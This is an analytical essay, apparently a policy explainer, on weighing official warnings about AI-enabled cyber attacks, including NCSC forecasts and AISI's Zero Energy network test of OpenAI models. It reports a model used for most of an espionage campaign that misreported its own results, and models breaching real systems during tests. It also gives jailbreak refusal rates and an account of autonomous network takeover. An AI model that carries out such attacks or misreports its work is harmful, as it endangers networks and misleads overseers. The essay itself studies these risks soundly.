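Diplomacy also shapes how warnings are written. The US agencies opened their statement of 2 December with two paragraphs on American leadership in technology before discussing the discoveries. Burnham's warning supported his call for an international agreement, in which Britain could expect a prominent role because it had its own testing institute. A reader therefore can't assume that every sentence is meant to inform, though these motives don't make the warnings false.

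### Pressure to play a danger down

Governments and companies can also benefit from keeping the public calm. After the encryption warnings, Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity firms soared. On 5 December the Trump administration, Anthropic and OpenAI issued coordinated statements to ease people's fears, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026). An unnamed US official told them: "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

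That was very probably true, but everyone involved had a reason to say it. The administration wanted to steady markets and had been promoting AI as a source of American strength. The companies sell services that rely on encryption, and they could expect tighter regulation if people blamed them for breaking it. They had also consulted the government on what to disclose and when, so the two reassurances are best treated as a joint position. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, also urged calm, calling the change of encryption a strategic priority, not an emergency. His view is somewhat more independent because he no longer answers to the agency, though he may still share assumptions with former colleagues.

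Reporting lines can also be a source of pressure. The Associated Press, relying on unnamed sources, reported that CAISSI, the American testing centre, has an informal reporting line to a White House office, and that this has raised concerns about the centre's independence. PBS News published the account on 8 November.

An informal reporting line is more likely to affect which models the centre tests first, when it publishes, and how it words a finding that might embarrass the president than to change the test results themselves. Outsiders would find such changes hard to detect, because the public can't see that a report was postponed. A reader can adjust for this by considering whether a finding suits the White House. If CAISI reports that an American model is safe while the White House wants to promote it, the finding needs support from its published methods or from another tester. A report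 of a serious flaw in the same model deserves more trust, because White House influence is unlikely to explain it. AISI is also part of a government department, so the same adjustment applies to its findings whenever a minister has a clear preference.

### The argument that officials inflate threats

Scholars were making a general case against cyber warnings well before the current generation of AI. In 2011 Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, published *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* They used the term "threat inflation" for attempts by elites to create more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. They argued that American officials and advisers were describing cyber catastrophes and demanding regulation and spending while offering little evidence that the public could verify. Journalists then repeated the claims. Brito and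 Watkins compared this with the run-up to the Iraq war and warned of a "cyber-industrial complex" of agencies and contractors that profit from alarm. They recommended ending the apocalyptic language, declassifying evidence and distinguishing between different dangers, so that nobody cites common espionage as evidence that a devastating attack is near.

The political scientist Myriam Dunn Cavelty had studied the American debate about cyber-terrorism four years earlier. She found that cyber-terrorism had become a prominent political concern even though no attack had clearly fitted the term. She attributed this largely to how officials and experts had framed the danger, combining fear of terrorism with unease about computers.

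Both arguments have something in common with securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treat calling something a security threat as a political act. A speaker declares that something valuable faces an existential threat and, if the audience accepts this, can justify emergency measures that would not pass in ordinary politics. The theory leaves open whether the danger is real. Applied to the week's warnings, it separates Burnham from the NSA. Burnham spoke of a threat to human control but asked mostly for ordinary measures, such as a bill and a treaty. The NSA was reportedly considering requiring mathematicians to hold security clearances before they work on a theoretical problem, which is much closer to an emergency measure.

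Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2009 that speakers on cyber security often present political questions as technical ones that only experts can judge, which discourages everyone else from objecting. Even most experts could not see the evidence behind the encryption warning.

The threat-inflation argument can explain why an official might exaggerate, but it can't establish that the official did. Doctors earn money from treating illness, and most of the illnesses they diagnose are still real. Readers need to know whether the official would have given the same warning if the danger were absent or much smaller. The Anthropic and OpenAI statement makes that unlikely for encryption, because two companies confirmed the flaws and began changing their own systems. There is no comparable confirmation for Burnham's warning about control.

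Secrecy can also lead agencies to understate a risk. An agency that has to protect a source, or avoid helping attackers, may leave out its best evidence and make a milder claim that the rest can support. Whitehouse declined to name the affected algorithms or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Someone who assumes that officials always exaggerate would have guessed on 2 December that the discoveries were minor or speculative, and been surprised when the companies confirmed them three days later.

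A warning that goes against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight than one that serves it. The Trump administration has staked a good deal on the AI industry, so its admission that AI had weakened existing encryption is more credible than a similar claim from a rival government. The companies' warnings are harder to judge, because admitting that their models find flaws in systems the internet depends on invites regulation but also advertises how capable the models are. Their decision to stop customers from using the models to develop new attacks is better evidence of concern than the admission, because it limits a product they sell.

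### Warnings that share a source

When several officials repeat the same report, their warnings can look like independent evidence. To find out whether warnings rest on the same report or dataset, a reader has to trace each one back to the people who made the original observations.

| Warning or endorsement | Where the information came from | Source shared with |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham on human control, 30 November | AISI's letter and conversations with heads of AI companies | Metreweli, in part |
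| Metreweli on AI risks, 5 December | MI6's own reporting and probably AISI's letter | Burnham, in part |
| CISA on AI-enabled attacks, 1 December | Incidents that CISA handled, with Canadian help on the text | Possibly the FBI |
| FBI on AI-enabled attacks, 5 December | Presumably its investigations and reports from victims | Possibly CISA |
| NSA advisory and US joint statement, 2 December | Disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI | NCSC and the eight companies |
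| NCSC on encryption, 3 December | The NSA, through classified channels | All the other encryption warnings |
| Eight technology companies on encryption, 2 December | Anthropic and OpenAI's own discoveries, and at least one briefing | All the other encryption warnings |

The five main British and American warnings of the week therefore rested on about three bodies of evidence: AISI's work on advanced models, incident reports, and the discoveries about encryption. These are not fully separate, because Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the encryption discoveries and also provide some of the models and information AISI relies on. Incident reports are the most independent, since victims can learn of a break-in without an AI company telling them.

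The warnings about encryption are the clearest case of repetition. Anthropic and OpenAI had made the discoveries, and Paoletto lists both among the eight companies backing the US government's call. The NCSC presented its advice as a response to the American advisory, and Whitehouse said that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA".

Officials who repeat a claim can sometimes add evidence for it. Whitehouse called the discovery valid, but it is unclear from Martin's report whether mathematicians at GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, had checked the work or Whitehouse was passing on the NSA's conclusion. A check by GCHQ would be a real second opinion even though the information came from Washington, whereas repeating the NSA's conclusion would add almost nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI also said they had found the weaknesses separately, which is better than one company's word,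 although they did not say whether both had found the same ones.

On 22 June the NSA published a joint statement by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The five countries routinely share intelligence, so their agreement is not five separate findings. But each agency head could have checked the claim and refused to sign, so each signature is still some evidence that the claim is true.

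### The Butler Review

The British government's claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction are a well-known case of officials presenting thin intelligence with too much certainty. In September 2002 Tony Blair's government published a dossier on the weapons, and Blair told the House of Commons that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". Inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, examined what had gone wrong and reported in July 2004.

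Butler's committee found no evidence that anyone had deliberately distorted the intelligence. MI6 had few good human sources on Iraqi weapons, and it later doubted or withdrew reports from some of the most important ones. The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraqi forces could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. It came from an Iraqi military officer and reached MI6 through two intermediaries, one of them an established source. The committee concluded that the dossier should not have included the claim without explaining what it was believed to refer to, which was probably short-range battlefield weapons.

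The intelligence assessments given to ministers contained warnings about how limited the information was, but officials left most of those warnings out of the published dossier. Butler's committee judged that the dossier and Blair's speech had given readers the impression of fuller and firmer intelligence than the government had. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the headlines left out AISI's phrase "highly uncertain", which was in the directors' letter, although in that case anyone could read the original.

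Secrecy made the mistakes harder to catch. Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff thought some of the dossier's wording on chemical weapons was too strong. Their superiors overruled them, partly because of a new report so sensitive that the specialists were not allowed to see it. MI6 withdrew that report in July 2003. The committee said the specialists should have had the chance to judge it.

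Soghoian makes a similar complaint about encryption. As he understands it, the outside cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access if they speak. He wants the government to brief more outside cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. Publishing a mathematical attack could help people use it, which gives the government a reason to hesitate that Blair's did not have. But any competent cryptographer who saw the work could check the mathematics, whereas nobody in London could check what an Iraqi officer had told a friend.

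## Probability terms in official forecasts and how past forecasts turned out

The Butler Review also changed how British analysts write. It recommended that a senior official lead the profession of intelligence analysis, which led to the creation of the Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis (PHIA). PHIA's probability yardstick gives terms such as "likely" and "almost certain" fixed numerical ranges. Readers can use it to turn many official forecasts into numbers and, once a forecast's date has passed, check how accurate it was.

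### The British and American scales

The NCSC uses the yardstick for every judgement or prediction in its formal assessments. The British ranges below come from the government's 2025 guidance, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, and the American ranges come from the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies.

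| British term | Range | Nearest American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
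| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British scale has gaps, so an analyst who thinks an event has a 52% chance has no term for it. Analysts probably argue less about borderline cases because of the gaps, and few people can estimate the chance of a major hack to within five points anyway. The American scale has no gaps, and its "unlikely" covers a wider range. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which could cause trouble in a document that both governments sign.

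According to *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, British officials chose terms to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. That is hard to believe for "realistic possibility", which means at least a 40% chance on the UK's probability yardstick. Many people would use the same phrase for a 10% chance of rain.

Neither scale includes "could", "may" or "might". Under the British guidance, analysts should avoid terms that imply a judgement without making clear what the judgement is. Speeches are exempt from these rules, so a reader first needs to know whether a forecast comes from an assessment or from a speech about one.

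### Probability and confidence

Probability describes how likely an event is, while confidence describes how good the basis for that estimate is. Someone tossing an ordinary coin can give heads a 50% chance with high confidence. Someone asked about a match between two unfamiliar football teams might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and would change the estimate a good deal on learning that one team's best player was injured.

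British analysts rate their confidence separately from the probability, and *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also tells them to distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. The American directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel found in 2023 that analysts confuse them too. In two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, they asked participants to turn statements with confidence terms into numbers. A lower confidence level mostly changed participants' probability estimates, when it should mainly have widened the range they gave.

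In AISI's letter to Burnham, "highly uncertain" is closer to a statement of confidence than of probability. A reader who takes it to mean "improbable" confuses the two, which is the mistake that Irwin and Mandel describe.

The NCSC's assessments of January 2024 and May 2025 gave probability terms but no confidence ratings, so readers could not tell how easily new intelligence might change a judgement that something was "unlikely". In 2024 the NCSC did state its assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", and warned that one could change its conclusions about malware.

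### How readers interpret the terms

In 1951, the CIA's office for national estimates wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who ran the office, what the phrase meant, and was surprised to hear that Kent had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He polled only a small group, informally, but they had written the sentence together, so outside readers would probably have differed at least as much.

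In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has its own scale of probability terms, and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Even with the official definitions available, the volunteers gave numbers closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. Printing the numerical range beside the term helped. Budescu's team later repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern. Readers may therefore overrate small dangers, since a "remote chance" sounds more probable to them than to the analyst.

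Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the US intelligence community's scale of probability terms in 2019 with 924 people. Some saw the numerical range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click to open the full table or hover over a term to see its range, and a control group got no help. Readers who saw the bracketed numbers interpreted the terms in line with the official scale 66% of the time, compared with 32% in the control group. The clickable table and the hover text made little difference.

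The NCSC prints the yardstick once, near the start of an assessment, and then uses the terms without their ranges. This format is closer to the ones that failed than to the one that worked. Legislators and journalists can fix this in their own copies by writing the range beside each term.

News reports and press releases also often change the term. In January 2024 the NCSC assessed that AI would "likely" contribute to the global threat of ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), but its press release said "expected". In May 2025 the minister Pat McFadden said AI "is going to" make attacks more frequent and intense, as Tech Monitor reported. The NCSC had written "almost certainly", which means at least 95% on the yardstick, so the minister overstated the probability by five percentage points at most. The same article made a larger error by understating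 another probability. It reported that AI would "likely" help attackers exploit known flaws, where the NCSC had again written "almost certainly". "Likely" means between 55% and 75% on the yardstick.

### Checking the NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC has published three sets of forecasts about AI and cyber attacks. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, covered the next two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. In November 2026 the agency published a third assessment and an annual review with forecasts to 2028, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *NCSC annual review*. Much of the evidence for checking these forecasts comes from the agency's later reports, including a blog post that Martin (2026) reported on in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

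| Date | Forecast | Term | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 and May 2025 | AI increases the number and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Uncheckable: nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out: public reports from 2024 describe simpler uses |
| January 2024 | AI gives minimal help with moving through a victim's network, even to highly capable states | None | Probably not borne out: Anthropic reported such use in 2025 |
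| January 2024 | AI contributes to the ransomware threat | Likely | Uncheckable: almost any use by a ransomware gang would count |
| January 2024 | Criminal and commercial markets supply better AI tools from about 2025 | Almost certain | Borne out: attackers buy cheap access to capable models |
| May 2025 | A wider range of attackers gets AI tools for break-ins | Highly likely | Borne out: organisations in several sectors report such attacks |
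| May 2025 | Criminals use AI more by 2027 | Highly likely | Borne out: the NCSC reports a marked rise since September |
| May 2025 | Finding and exploiting software flaws is AI's most significant contribution to attacks | Highly likely | Still open, but looks right |
| May 2025 | Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Still open |
| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Uncheckable: no measure of vulnerability |
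| November 2026 | Ransomware attack with AI-powered malware hits critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Still open |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Still open, though "routinely" needs a threshold |
| November 2026 | AI acts as a "force multiplier" | Almost certain | Uncheckable |

Incident counts can do little to settle whether the forecast that AI would increase attacks was correct. In the year to August 2025, the impact of incidents rose as forecast, but their volume did not. The NCSC's incident team supported victims in 429 cases that year, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. That was almost exactly the previous year's number, but the agency rated 204 of the cases nationally significant, up from 89. *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (Jarnecki,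 2025) points out that "highly significant" incidents, the most serious group, grew by 50%.

The figures fell the following year. Constantin reports that the NCSC supported 337 cases in the twelve months to August 2026 and rated 80 of them nationally significant. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reports that in April the agency's head, Richard Horne, had called the number of incidents "fairly steady". Serious attacks may have fallen sharply over the summer, or the agency may have changed what it counts. Either way, the totals include attacks that had nothing to do with AI, and anyone who used the 2025 figures to confirm the forecast would have to accept the 2026 figures as evidence against it.

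The NCSC's clearest miss is its forecast that AI would give even the best-resourced states "minimal uplift" in moving through networks by January 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in an espionage campaign, including harvesting passwords and moving between machines inside victims' networks. Claude's help was probably more than minimal, though it may have been modest, since the campaign succeeded against only a few of its targets and Claude sometimes claimed results it hadn't achieved.

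That campaign does not settle the forecast about fully automated attacks, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The incidents of summer 2026, when models from four companies reached real systems during security tests, do not settle it either. Those break-ins were automated, but they were hardly advanced and no attacker had ordered them. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases the models used basic means such as exposed passwords.

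Newer tests make the forecast look less reliable. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two models solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. An analyst writing that month would probably put the chance of a fully automated advanced attack above 35%. But the forecast is about what attackers will do, and laboratory tests of what they might soon be able to do don't prove it wrong. The deadline is also unclear, because "to 2027" could mean the end of that year or the start of it, which is only a few weeks after the NCSC's publication.

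The NCSC deserves some credit for its forecast about software flaws. In January 2024 it expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering, or tricking people into handing over access. Sixteen months later it instead put the discovery and exploitation of flaws first. Horne's speech of November 2026 was largely about flaws that AI can now find at great scale. The forecast about flaws is better evidence of skill than a forecast that criminals would use AI more, because several other kinds of attack could have turned out to matter most.

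The NCSC made the forecasts and also supplies much of the evidence for judging them, since it handles the incidents and decides which ones to describe in public. Even an honest analyst who expected AI-assisted attacks may be quicker to recognise one. Outside evidence, such as Anthropic's report, is therefore worth more for checking the forecasts than another NCSC statement.

### The two-year forecast

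The forecast that attracted the most attention in November 2026 was about critical national infrastructure, such as the systems that supply power, water, food and health care. The NCSC judged AI-powered attacks on it "highly likely", or 80–90%, within two years. But its press release had the headline "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no probability term. The headline in ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) used "will", while the summary of the same story used "likely". Readers could therefore take the probability to be 100% from either headline, or about 65% from the ABC summary.

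The event the NCSC forecast, at least one ransomware attack that uses AI-powered malware, is also narrower and probably milder than the headlines suggest. Ransomware already hits British infrastructure fairly often. In June 2024, for example, an attack on the laboratory company Synnovis disrupted blood tests at London hospitals. Between January and May 2026, the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, according to Computer Weekly. Most of those were presumably not ransomware, but another ransomware attack somewhere in these sectors by 2028 is close to certain.

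The forecast therefore depends mostly on what counts as "AI-powered". If the term includes malware partly written with a chatbot, 80–90% looks too low. If the malware must query an AI model while it spreads, the probability is much harder to judge. The NCSC could publish its criteria now, before there is a particular attack to argue about. It could also clarify the deadline, because "by 2028" may mean about fourteen months from the announcement, while "within two years" means twenty-four.

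The NCSC did not give a probability for a national blackout, which a board member may picture on hearing this forecast. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes a related forecast the agency had made in June, that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. That would be far more serious than a single ransomware attack, and the agency gave it a lower probability, 55–75%.

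Horne's own speech was less precise. He said the country faced "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). "Real prospect" is not on the yardstick, but readers can check "unprecedented" against the yearly totals the NCSC publishes. If the next annual review reports fewer than 429 supported cases, and the agency has not changed how it counts them, the rise was not unprecedented.

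### "Months, not years"

In the joint statement of 22 June, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the Five Eyes cyber security agencies made two similarly worded forecasts. One was that frontier models would fundamentally transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The other was that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". The agencies used no terms from either government's scale in these forecasts.

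The signatories' claim that assumptions "can" go out of date quickly has held up, though a single example is enough to make it true. On 22 September Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC announced a marked rise, so winter plans based on the September picture would have been out of date by November.

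The claim about transformation is harder to assess because the signatories never explained what they meant by a transformation. Attackers now work faster and more cheaply, but the NCSC wrote in November that they were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their AI agents' tools gave them "no new capability". Staff at a hospital overwhelmed by cheap, familiar attacks may well feel that something fundamental has changed, while someone who expected new kinds of attack could just as fairly say that it hasn't.

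Some coverage reported a third claim that the agencies had not made. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), put such attacks in the future, although the signatories had written that adversaries were already using AI. Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* turned a warning about changing risks into a forecast of disaster. The absence of a catastrophe by December therefore counts against Gizmodo's headline rather than the agencies' warning.

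### The Brier score

Forecasters who use probabilities are rarely simply right or wrong. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. Let *f* be the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

(*f* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A 95% forecast that comes true scores (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025. A 45% forecast of something that does not happen scores (0.45 − 0)², or 0.2025. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. Squaring the gap makes confident mistakes expensive, so a 95% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.9025.

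A single score means little, since a 45% forecast should fail more often than not. The average over many forecasts is more useful. Four of the NCSC's forecasts in the table above have both a probability term and a clear result. Taking "unlikely" as 30%, "highly likely" as 85% and "almost certain" as 95%, the scores are:

- advanced uses of AI before 2025 (30%, did not happen): 0.09
- markets supply better AI tools (95%, happened): 0.0025
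- a wider range of attackers gets AI tools (85%, happened): 0.0225
- criminals use AI more (85%, happened): 0.0225

The average of about 0.034 looks excellent partly because three of the four forecasts are versions of the same prediction, that more people would use AI for crime. Few informed people in 2024 or 2025 would have bet against that. The average also leaves out the forecasts that nobody can check and the incorrect forecast about network movement, which had no probability attached.

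The average score depends heavily on one harder forecast, which gave a 30% chance that someone would carry out a fully automated advanced attack before the deadline. The forecast scores 0.49 if this happens, raising the average to about 0.13, and 0.09 if it doesn't, for an average of about 0.05. The NCSC's record is therefore decent but too short to show much skill. It gives some reason to trust the agency on the direction of change. There is less evidence on how well it judges speed, and the miss suggests it may have been too cautious.

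### How well intelligence analysts forecast

Canada has a much larger record. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their judgements, and coders checked what had happened.

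The study measured the analysts' accuracy in two ways. Discrimination is how well forecasts give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The analysts' forecasts accounted for about 76% of the variation in outcomes, which is very good. Calibration is how closely probabilities match frequencies, so that events rated at 75% happen about 75% of the time. The calibration error, the average squared gap between the two, was about 0.016, which corresponds to a typical gap of roughly 13 percentage points.

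Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts called probable happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called improbable happened less often. The underconfidence was greater on hard questions and on questions that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes removed much of it by mechanically pushing the probabilities towards 0 or 100%.

The Canadian analysts' results are surprising given Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of 284 political experts, who were often overconfident. The analysts may have been more careful because managers reviewed their drafts and senior officials would remember a bad mistake. Their questions may also have been easier, since governments often ask whether a president will still be in office in six months, and the answer is usually yes. Barnes had run the unit he was studying, which could have biased his findings, though the outcomes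 were mostly matters of public fact.

I would not adjust the NCSC's numbers based on this study. If British cyber analysts are like the Canadian analysts, events they call "highly likely" would probably happen slightly more often than 80–90% of the time, but it is very uncertain that they are. The Canadians wrote confidential reports about politics, where the past is a fair guide, whereas the NCSC writes public documents about a technology that changes within months. The study is better evidence against the idea that intelligence forecasts are generally worthless or always alarmist.

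Public warnings by politicians have a different record. On 11 October 2012 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, told business leaders in New York that attackers could cause a "cyber Pearl Harbor", with physical destruction and loss of life. He described derailed trains, contaminated water and power cuts across large parts of the country. He also asked Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill that had stalled in the Senate two months earlier. Critics of threat inflation often cite the speech.

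The cyber attack on the scale of Pearl Harbor that Panetta warned of had not hit the United States by December 2026. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in 2015, and in 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya cost companies around the world billions of dollars. The NCSC said an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 could have left 500,000 people without power if it had worked. These attacks were serious, and they show that Panetta's warning had some basis. But none of them caused destruction on the scale he described, and *How much should the UK worry about cyberattacks* (LSE Politics and Policy, 2025) argues that most cyber attacks are temporary and reversible.

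Panetta's warning can't get a Brier score because he gave neither a probability nor a date. If he had given a probability for the next ten years, he would have scored 0.64 for saying 80% and 0.0025 for saying 5%. The speech might have been worth giving even at 5%, since that chance of mass casualties would justify a good deal of spending on defence. The audience could not tell which probability he meant. The Canadian analysts knew they were committing themselves to a number, and this probably matters more than whether the forecaster works in intelligence or politics.

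### Warnings that people heed

Officials can fairly say that a warning may look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored the year as two digits. When little went wrong, many people decided that the danger had been a myth.

The claim that a warning prevented the harm it predicted is sometimes right, but it can excuse any failed forecast, so it needs evidence of its own. People must have acted on the warning in time, and those who ignored it should have done worse. Countries that spent relatively little on the year 2000 problem also had few failures, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. Their experience doesn't show that all of the spending was unnecessary, because they used a lot of software that programmers abroad had already repaired.

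Software makers released patches at a record rate after the Five Eyes warning in June, and attacks had not risen comparably by September. The patches may not explain this, since attacks rose in the autumn despite them. Software makers may have been responding to the warning, but they were probably also fixing flaws that AI had helped them find, which they would have done anyway. A better test is whether attacks grew faster against organisations that were slow to patch. Because those organisations have always suffered more, a higher number of attacks against them would not be enough.

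The reply does little to defend the "cyber Pearl Harbor" warning. It would work only if defenders had closed the gaps that worried Panetta, but Horne complained in 2026 that organisations in Britain had tolerated known weaknesses for decades. If he is right, good defences are not the main reason Britain has escaped a catastrophic attack. Hostile states may have feared retaliation, or found it more useful to spy on the networks than to wreck them.

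Forecasters can avoid much of this argument by giving two probabilities, one for what happens if people act and one for what happens if they don't. In May 2025 the NCSC gave only the second, a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable "assuming a lag, or no change" in defences. With both, a board could have seen how much risk the agency expected better security to remove, and anyone could later have checked the forecast that applied against what happened.

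## Checking warnings about AI-enabled cyber attacks

Warnings about AI-enabled cyber attacks usually claim both that AI models can carry out serious attacks and that attackers are using them. Tests can support the first claim, but the second requires evidence from real incidents. The NCSC made both claims. On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. On 1 December it called the result of a new AISI test "a significant step up in cyber capability", as KBY Technologies reported.

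### The Zero Energy test

The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier cyber ranges, imitated a small, weakly defended company network, and its designers left a weak route for models to find. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built harder ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far.

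Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separately administered parts for corporate work, management and research. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and the computers ran security software. AISI did not plant a way in. It wanted to know whether models could find a route by themselves, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team.

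AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range. Each began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
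| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

Headlines mostly used the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports both that time and the median, which is about three times as long. Some coverage also compared the model's five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it. A test can take longer to build than to pass, and nobody measured how long skilled human attackers would need on Zero Energy.

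AISI's staff also saw both Astra models form hypotheses about the network, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. This qualitative observation is harder for outsiders to check than a count of successful runs, but it matters for the warning because a model that only repeats known techniques is easier to defend against.

### The limits of the test

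AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions of its models, so the runs measured what the models can do without the restrictions a paying customer would face. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of at least one success. But one answer is not enough for a fifteen-hour attack, which takes a great many requests, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to those it considers risky.

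Automated security software ran throughout AISI's tests, but no team watched for intruders or responded to them, so the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network. How much this matters depends on how good real defenders are. In August, The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) described an exercise in which authorised human testers gained high-level control at both organisations they attacked. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are a tiny sample, but they show that having a security team does not guarantee a response. Timing also matters, because a run of median length that began at six on a Friday evening would end before half past nine on Saturday morning, and many companies have nobody at work during those hours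 to notice it.

AISI also misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models reach internal services that should have been accessible only after breaking through the outer machines. The models still had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore good evidence about moving through a network and much weaker evidence about getting into one, although many headlines described a break-in. The head start can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had it too and still failed. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

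Zero Energy differed from most company networks in other ways. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Thesis9 points out that a larger network has more ways in but is also harder to navigate.

AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' ability, because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might well have produced stronger results. But it would be a poor description of their chances against a defended company, because a good security team might have stopped some of the twelve runs and so lowered the success rate.

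### What twelve out of twelve establishes

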